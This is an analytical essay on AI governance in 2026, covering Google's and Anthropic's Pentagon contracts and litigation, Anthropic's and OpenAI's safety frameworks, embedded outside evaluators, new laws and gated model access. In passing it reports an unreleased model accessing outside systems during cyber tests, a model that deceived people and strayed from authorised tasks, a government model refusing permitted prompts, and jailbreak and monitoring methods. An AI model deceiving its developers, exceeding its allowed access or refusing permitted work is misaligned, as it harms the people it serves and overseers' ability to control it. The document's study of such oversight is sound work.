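Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the first of these terms has no legal weight. He reads "should not be used for" to mean that such use would be unwelcome, so the Pentagon could go ahead without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, adds that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to be involved between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

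The remaining limit is the word "lawful", which does exclude some things. For example, US law restricts the government's power to spy on its own citizens. But legal experts told Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system analyse it, which would amount to mass surveillance. So the contract probably allows much of what the employees feared.

Google defended the deal in a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), saying it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of companies that support national security. A spokesperson said Google remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, told staff that staying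 engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). None of these statements contradicts the lawyers' reading of the contract, because Google could sincerely oppose these uses and still have no power to prevent them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

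When Google signed, it had recently seen what could happen to a company that refused. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

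On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day.

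The three companies took quite different positions:

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose, as reported | All lawful use | All lawful use except two prohibited uses |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight | Apparently some contractual limits | Prohibited |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight | OpenAI claims protection, but critics see loopholes | Prohibited |
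| Safety settings | Google adjusts them on request | OpenAI says it keeps control | Anthropic trains the model but can't alter it once deployed |
| Result | Contract signed | Contract signed | Designated a supply chain risk |

Bullock cautions that OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and that other clauses may undermine the published ones.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage national security systems and did not authorise a ban on all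 business with military contractors. But she noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not a supply chain risk in the legal sense.

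Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Lin's ruling was still in effect after the September decision, so only one of the two designations stood.

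The government's conduct makes its stated fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "we are very close here". A new contract would have removed the risk if it lay in the restrictions themselves, but the designation would then be a bargaining tool, and other suppliers would learn that asking for restrictions is dangerous. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

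### What a developer can see on a classified network

Anthropic could not have enforced its two restrictions by technical means, because a company can watch for misuse only if its customers' requests pass through its own servers. The military keeps classified networks separate from commercial ones, so the supplier has to hand over the model, and the requests never leave the classified network.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model after deployment. The government version of Claude has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic therefore has no independent way to check whether the customer keeps its promise to follow the usage policy.

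Google has described its own arrangement as "API access", meaning that the customer's software sends requests to the model through a standard interface. Turner says management used this description to reassure staff. The details are not public, but he doubts that the arrangement gives Google any oversight, because he thinks the servers are probably inside the military's computing cluster with no connection back to Google.

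A model keeps its training wherever it is deployed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A model trained to refuse to pick targets might also refuse on a classified network, even with nobody from the company watching. The clause on safety settings in Google's contract may therefore matter more than the vague wording on weapons, because Google has reportedly agreed to help weaken the one safeguard that would still work where the company cannot monitor the model's use.

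A supplier can also ask how a customer is using its model. An Anthropic executive apparently asked a software contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. The Pentagon's risk assessment cited the question as evidence of the company's "hostile posture", although Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the use.

The employees who wrote to Pichai concluded that Google should reject all classified work because they saw no other way to guarantee that the company would not contribute to serious harm. Their position is consistent, but it would also rule out classified work on translation and defensive cybersecurity. Turner signed the letter even though he disagreed with where it set the limit.

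Auditing is possible despite secrecy. Anthropic holds a Top Secret facility clearance, so people with the right clearances could in principle inspect logs on a company's behalf, or a government inspector could do so for Congress. The Pentagon would have to agree to this in the contract, or Congress would have to require it.

### Employee protest in 2018 and 2026

Employees had much less influence in 2026 than they had over Project Maven. A former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' position and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. The company never clearly announced the new contract internally, so some staff did not know about it. The letter eventually gained around a thousand signatures, and Google responded in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

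Competition also made protest less effective. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google's refusal would not have left the Pentagon without a supplier. Even after the successful protest of 2018, Project Maven continued without Google, and Palantir now sells the system. According to The Decoder, the US military has used it, with support from Claude, to select targets in the conflict with Iran.

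Turner tried a different approach, reasoning that Google would not care much if 100 ordinary engineers quit but could hardly do without Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act, and Turner wrote a 25-page plan for a review body that Dean would appoint.

The body would have had seven seats, two of them for the cloud division, and could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Management could have overruled the body but would have had to disclose that it had done so in a yearly report to all AI employees. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the plan, but Turner never received an assessment. Dean did sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, though there is no public evidence that he threatened to resign over Google's own contract.

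The protests may have had some effect anyway. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because of the Maven protest and the legal brief. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google also left a $100 million drone-swarm programme. Turner takes the withdrawal as a sign that the company's ethics review can still stop some projects. But a drone swarm is plainly a weapon, and reviewers of a contract for a general-purpose model have no particular use to object to.

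René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, resigned in June and said he would not work for "militaries engaging in offensive warfare" (Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026)). Turner made his own resignation public in July. Dean had left by early August, but Turner acknowledges that no public information links Dean's departure to the contract. Resigning keeps people from contributing to work they object to, but it also removes from the company the people most likely to object next time.

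### Should companies or governments decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". There is a serious argument behind the rhetoric, which is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If a few companies supply a technology that armies depend on, their executives could make defence policy, and nothing guarantees that they would always use this power for restraint. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that remains essential to military operations while reserving control over lawful uses.

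A Pentagon official's testimony about the negotiations supports this concern. According to the official, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

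Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons was largely a warning about the product, and a manufacturer can usually tell better than its customer when a product is unreliable. Its restriction on surveillance was more of a political judgment, since Anthropic wanted to prohibit something that the law may allow. A company has no special authority to decide for the country whether to prohibit it. Like any business, it can still refuse to take part if the customer knows the terms before signing and can go elsewhere.

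The democratic argument is also stronger for Congress than for the Pentagon. Legislators are elected too, and they could define how much human control a weapon needs or restrict the purchase of personal data. Axios notes that without new laws, Pentagon contracts may still have loopholes. Until Congress acts, "any lawful use" lets the executive branch decide most of these questions, often in secret.

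### The case for a protected veto

Sahoo and colleagues propose a veto so that such decisions don't depend on the goodwill of executives. A committee could block the transfer or deployment of research that met a condition set in advance, such as a credible prospect of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or a breach of international law. The process would include appeals and protection against retaliation, and people from the communities most at risk would have binding votes. A university could write such limits into its licences, require annual reports on how the licensee uses the technology and reserve a right to audit.

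The toy model, in which six actors without a veto can enforce only about 13% of their responsibility, is weak support for the idea. Most of the shortfall comes from dividing responsibility equally among the six. Even with perfect coordination, the formula would give only 17%, although six actors who coordinate perfectly ought to be able to enforce all of their responsibility.

The model's figure of 100% with a veto is an assumption. To derive a figure, Sahoo and colleagues would need to estimate how likely the veto holders are to notice a risk, act on it and have their decision respected. If each of these steps had an independent 80% chance, the result would be about 51%.

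A more informative part of the model treats restraint as a number *r* between 0 and 1. An organisation gains by being less restrained than its competitors. Restraint brings it some prestige, but also a penalty that grows with *r*². With the default values, when every organisation's restraint is 0.15, none can do better by changing its own. This result does follow from the assumptions, and it resembles what happened in February, when OpenAI announced a deal on the day that Anthropic lost its own. But the model again assumes the effect of a veto, by setting restraint to whatever level the rule requires.

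The historical precedents are also weaker than they look. Sahoo and colleagues cite nuclear inspections, institutional review boards and export controls, but acknowledge that review boards have no authority over how others later use research. Export controls give the government a veto over companies, whereas a company would need a veto over its own government. Nuclear inspectors check governments, but they must refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the most powerful states can protect themselves and their allies.

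A veto committee inside Google could have had the same weakness as the 2018 pledges, because the management that created it could also have abolished it. It would need a basis that management could not change alone, such as a law or a contract with an outside body. Anthropic's management held firm and the government, its customer, penalised the company, so a veto would also need protection from the customer. The two court rulings point in opposite directions on how much protection US law now gives.

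Congress could settle that by barring agencies from penalising a supplier for restrictions it disclosed before signing, while letting them buy from someone else. This would answer Thayer's concern about suppliers that keep control after the military depends on them, and it would protect a company that refuses. The military could still use AI to select targets if another capable company was willing to sell it a model.

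## Company safety frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have made commitments that depend on what a model can do, whereas Google's 2018 pledges ruled out certain uses of its technology. In a safety framework, a company names a danger, sets a capability threshold for it, tests its models against that threshold and states which safeguards a model needs once it reaches it. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Both companies wrote these policies voluntarily and can rewrite them, although California has required large AI developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026.

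### From a biological threshold to a safeguard

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that might cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. For the higher threshold, Anthropic has in mind weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

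Anthropic can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so it tests parts of the work. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card (the safety report published with it), the plans scored 25% on average when people had only the internet and 63% when they also had the model. The trial was small, and a good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold then in force but could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

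Anthropic calls these safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. When it was still planning them, Anthropic (2026) described four layers of protection against misuse. If someone asked Claude how to grow a dangerous pathogen, they would work roughly like this:

1. Anthropic checks what kind of access the user has. A vetted researcher may have an exemption from some of the filters.
2. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, scan the question and the answer as Claude writes it, and can cut the answer off.
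3. A slower system looks through conversations afterwards. A cheap model picks out suspicious ones for a stronger model to study.
4. If users have found a way around the filters (a jailbreak), staff patch the weakness and retrain the classifiers.

ASL-3 also covers theft of the model's parameters, because a thief could run the model without any classifiers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it helps experts develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

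Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave a lot to the company's judgment, and so do the standards for safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, says that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic has also moved toward less specific standards. It used to list the controls that future models would need, but found the lists too rigid and now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

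### Who makes the decision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people without a financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. This extra check is sensible because a company can nearly always point to a rival.

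The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Trust, which cannot block them. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides and can reject the advice, but the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

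Neither policy lets an outsider stop a release. The managers who want to sell a model also decide whether it has crossed a threshold, and they can propose moving the threshold. Anthropic, for example, disclosed four lapses when it reviewed its first year under its policy, including tests that it finished three days late and tests in one domain that were not designed to provide the safety margin it had promised. It judged the risk minimal in every case, which is plausible. But it responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, and it dropped the fixed margin.

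### Which commitments became weaker or stronger

The table covers the main revisions, leaving out two Anthropic updates in 2026 that mostly clarified definitions.

| Revision | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Longer interval between full tests; no fixed list of tests; ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
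| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Persuasion no longer tracked; requirements may change if a rival releases a similar model | More attention to misaligned models used inside the company |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | – |
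| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | – | Trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular staff; narrower threshold for AI-driven research | Must disclose that it has made redactions |

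The largest change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

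This argument is serious, and it resembles the one for accepting a military contract that a rival would take anyway. But Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before anyone had tested it. The old promise was also weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic had always been able to revise it. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead with a very capable model and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic itself would judge whether either condition was met, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

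OpenAI's revision was probably a smaller loosening than it looks in summary. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. But the older rating measured the risk that remained after safeguards, while the newer one mainly measures what the model can do, so the same model could get a higher rating without being any more dangerous to release. Fortune also reported a clearer loosening: OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

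### When a framework changed what a company did

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is good evidence that a safety framework can change a company's behaviour. The company added filters on a narrow set of weapons-related topics, even though it wasn't sure that the model was dangerous enough to need them. It accepted the extra work and the risk of blocking legitimate biologists. Without a threshold written in advance, it could easily have waited for clearer evidence.

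Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that amateurs were more likely to misuse the model through a jailbreak than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it. This explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

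OpenAI's main case began in August 2026, while it was preparing a model called Astra. The company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

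Another reason for the pause was an accident in which an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This is apparently what OpenAI calls the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", after the company that hosts many open-weight models. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and did not restart one of its largest runs until 28 August. It also began encrypting saved copies of the model and requiring it to pass an alignment test before employees could use it.

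OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September as its first model rated Critical for cyber capabilities, and restricted the most powerful of those capabilities to a small group of trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The delay was short but came at a financially costly time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had just insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

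Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

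It is less clear that the framework was responsible for this decision. A company can have release standards outside its framework, and a model that deceives its own users is also a bad product. The defect was in the model's behavior and had little to do with misuse by outsiders. Still, the decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a finished model for safety reasons, which is harder than adding filters to one it is about to sell.

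### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release, after training was over. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation company Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that a model may recognise a test, and that much of the risk depends on how the company developing the model monitors and controls it. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside that company, can also examine these issues.

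METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has the broadest access of Anthropic's independent evaluators. In October 2026 six of its staff began working at Anthropic with company equipment and access similar to an employee's. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may say that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

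OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access as well. In November the company announced four narrower agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports.
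- METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) for bad behaviour that the company's own tests missed. A test of OpenAI's monitoring systems is also planned.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the arrangement to contract work.

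The terms of OpenAI's pilot with Transluce, an outside laboratory, limit what the public will learn. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes, receives a full version that includes those results.

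OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal.

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the company's principles is that it should have time to fix a problem first. Security researchers also give software makers time to fix flaws, and a delay makes sense for a jailbreak that anyone could copy. It makes much less sense for a finding that a company broke its own policy, because nobody could exploit that.

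Most of this work concerns models that might act against their developers. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. An evaluator who studies whether Astra deceives OpenAI will not necessarily learn how easily a stranger could use Astra to plan a poisoning. SecureBio's role at Anthropic may be more relevant to misuse than METR's, but its terms have attracted far less attention.

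### METR's dispute with Anthropic's risk reports

METR, which had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, concluded in May 2026 that the February report's section on automated AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). One of its reasons was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic expected to revise the section.

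In November METR found that the next report, from August, had understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. This matters for misuse because a company whose models improve twice as fast has half as long to prepare its biological safeguards.

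Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling. The company meets it if it observes or expects overall AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR may have influenced the decision, but in making it Anthropic did not accept that its August report was wrong.

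Under the policy, Anthropic must now get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past this threshold, and the reviewer must see almost everything. Anthropic has also promised to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development. It does not have to stop development unless one of the two situations described above applies.

The redactions are the weak point, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also stressed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on a question about which Anthropic's staff, who saw the same evidence, were also uncertain. This is still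 much better than trusting Anthropic alone, since METR has twice said publicly that the company's reports were inadequate.

### What the law now requires

According to GovAI, voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
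| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |

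California's law is unusual because it lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty if a developer does not follow its own published framework. The attorney general can also seek one if a developer makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the developer still chooses the thresholds in its framework, and can change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore legally drop a safeguard from its framework because it is too expensive. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company that spends billions on computing.

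OpenAI and Anthropic both address legal requirements in documents separate from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. This separation keeps the voluntary policies readable, but a regulator may have trouble enforcing a promise that appears only in those policies.

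The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must consider four kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to its terms of service. A year later, its *Frontier Governance Framework* included risk tiers for harmful manipulation. The EU's rules appear to have led OpenAI to restore a category that it had removed when it was free to do so.

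Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for models with High cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute does not appear to have led to a penalty, and no fines under any of the three laws seem to be public. The case shows how vague wording in a framework can protect a company even when the law requires it to follow that framework.

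### Employees who report violations

Employees are often the only people who can see whether a company has skipped a test. Anthropic lets its staff report possible violations of its policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Any report about that officer must go to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

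A change in July 2026 made it slightly harder for some Anthropic employees to notice if a public risk report hides something important. Anthropic used to share unredacted reports with all regular staff, but now has to share them with only 200 or more. Other employees still receive a version with minimal redactions. The change has a good reason, since a growing company can't keep information secret if all its staff know it.

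SB 53 gives some of these protections legal force. It prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a violation or serious danger, whether to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. They can sue if they face it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law may not cover an engineer in another department who notices a problem. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

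### Scoring the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies on safety in an index. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C. In its survey response for the index, OpenAI stated that government institutes and private evaluators, including METR and Apollo, had tested early and final versions of its o3 model (Future of Life Institute, 2025). This statement does not show whether OpenAI would have delayed the model over a bad result.

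An overall grade is also a poor measure of whether a company keeps its promises, because it combines many things, including the quality of the promises. A company with modest commitments could keep all of them and still get a low grade. The third-party review that Anthropic commissions about once a year is a better measure, but it checks only whether the company followed its main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote a risk report on time without checking whether the report was right.

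Anthropic's public safety goals would be easier to score. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects. Anthropic graded itself on both, and launching a project is much easier than making one work. An evaluator who already works inside the company could do this grading instead and check the safeguards against biological misuse at the same time.

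## Limiting who can use a model, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

A company that considers a model dangerous can keep it from some people and still provide it to others. OpenAI made a well-known early attempt in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model tiny by today's standards. Anthropic now sells one model under two names and reserves the less restricted version for customers it has vetted.

### The staged release of GPT-2

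OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a piece of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, phishing and online abuse. It published the smallest of four versions and held back the rest, along with the training data and training code.

| Release date in 2019 | Parameters |
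|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between these releases, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers and watched for misuse. People surveyed by Cornell University researchers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But in November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, though it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

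Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. They also pointed out that academics could not check its results without access to the model. OpenAI's defenders thought the delay gave people time to prepare, and saw it as practice for models that really would be dangerous.

The delay probably prevented very little harm. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replica of the full model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original, and no wave of misuse followed. The argument that the delay was useful practice is stronger, because researchers used the time to study how to detect AI-written text and how people might abuse it. OpenAI could have been sincerely worried and still have welcomed the publicity.

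### How gated access works

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved developers send it requests. This is the basis of gated access today. Users never hold the parameters, so they can't retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the company can improve its filters at any time. But the filters still have to detect dangerous requests, and the arrangement fails if somebody steals the parameters.

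Identity checks make it harder for someone to come back under another name after the company has closed their account. They also help against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes industrial-scale distillation that uses thousands of fake accounts. But identity checks don't show what someone intends to do, and an employee with a spotless record can still misuse an account.

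Monitoring can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single request. But it often happens after the model has answered, and it requires the company to keep customers' data for a while, which many businesses dislike. The company can then withdraw access to prevent further use, but this doesn't stop someone who already has working attack code from using it.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, covers access control, monitoring and three other practices. These are filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model further to make it safer, and testing it before release. The test results help the developer decide who should get access to the model and which safeguards to release it with.

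Evidence on how well such safeguards work is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that they do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that developers vary widely in how much they share about them. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. That figure appears beside results on prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, so it may not apply directly to a user who asks for help with a weapon. It is also a year old. Even so, a company that relied only on filters would take a considerable risk with a very capable model, which is the main argument for also checking who the users are.

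### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, in what it called Project Glasswing. When it expanded the project, Anthropic said that a general release would need very strong safeguards against cyber misuse, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet.

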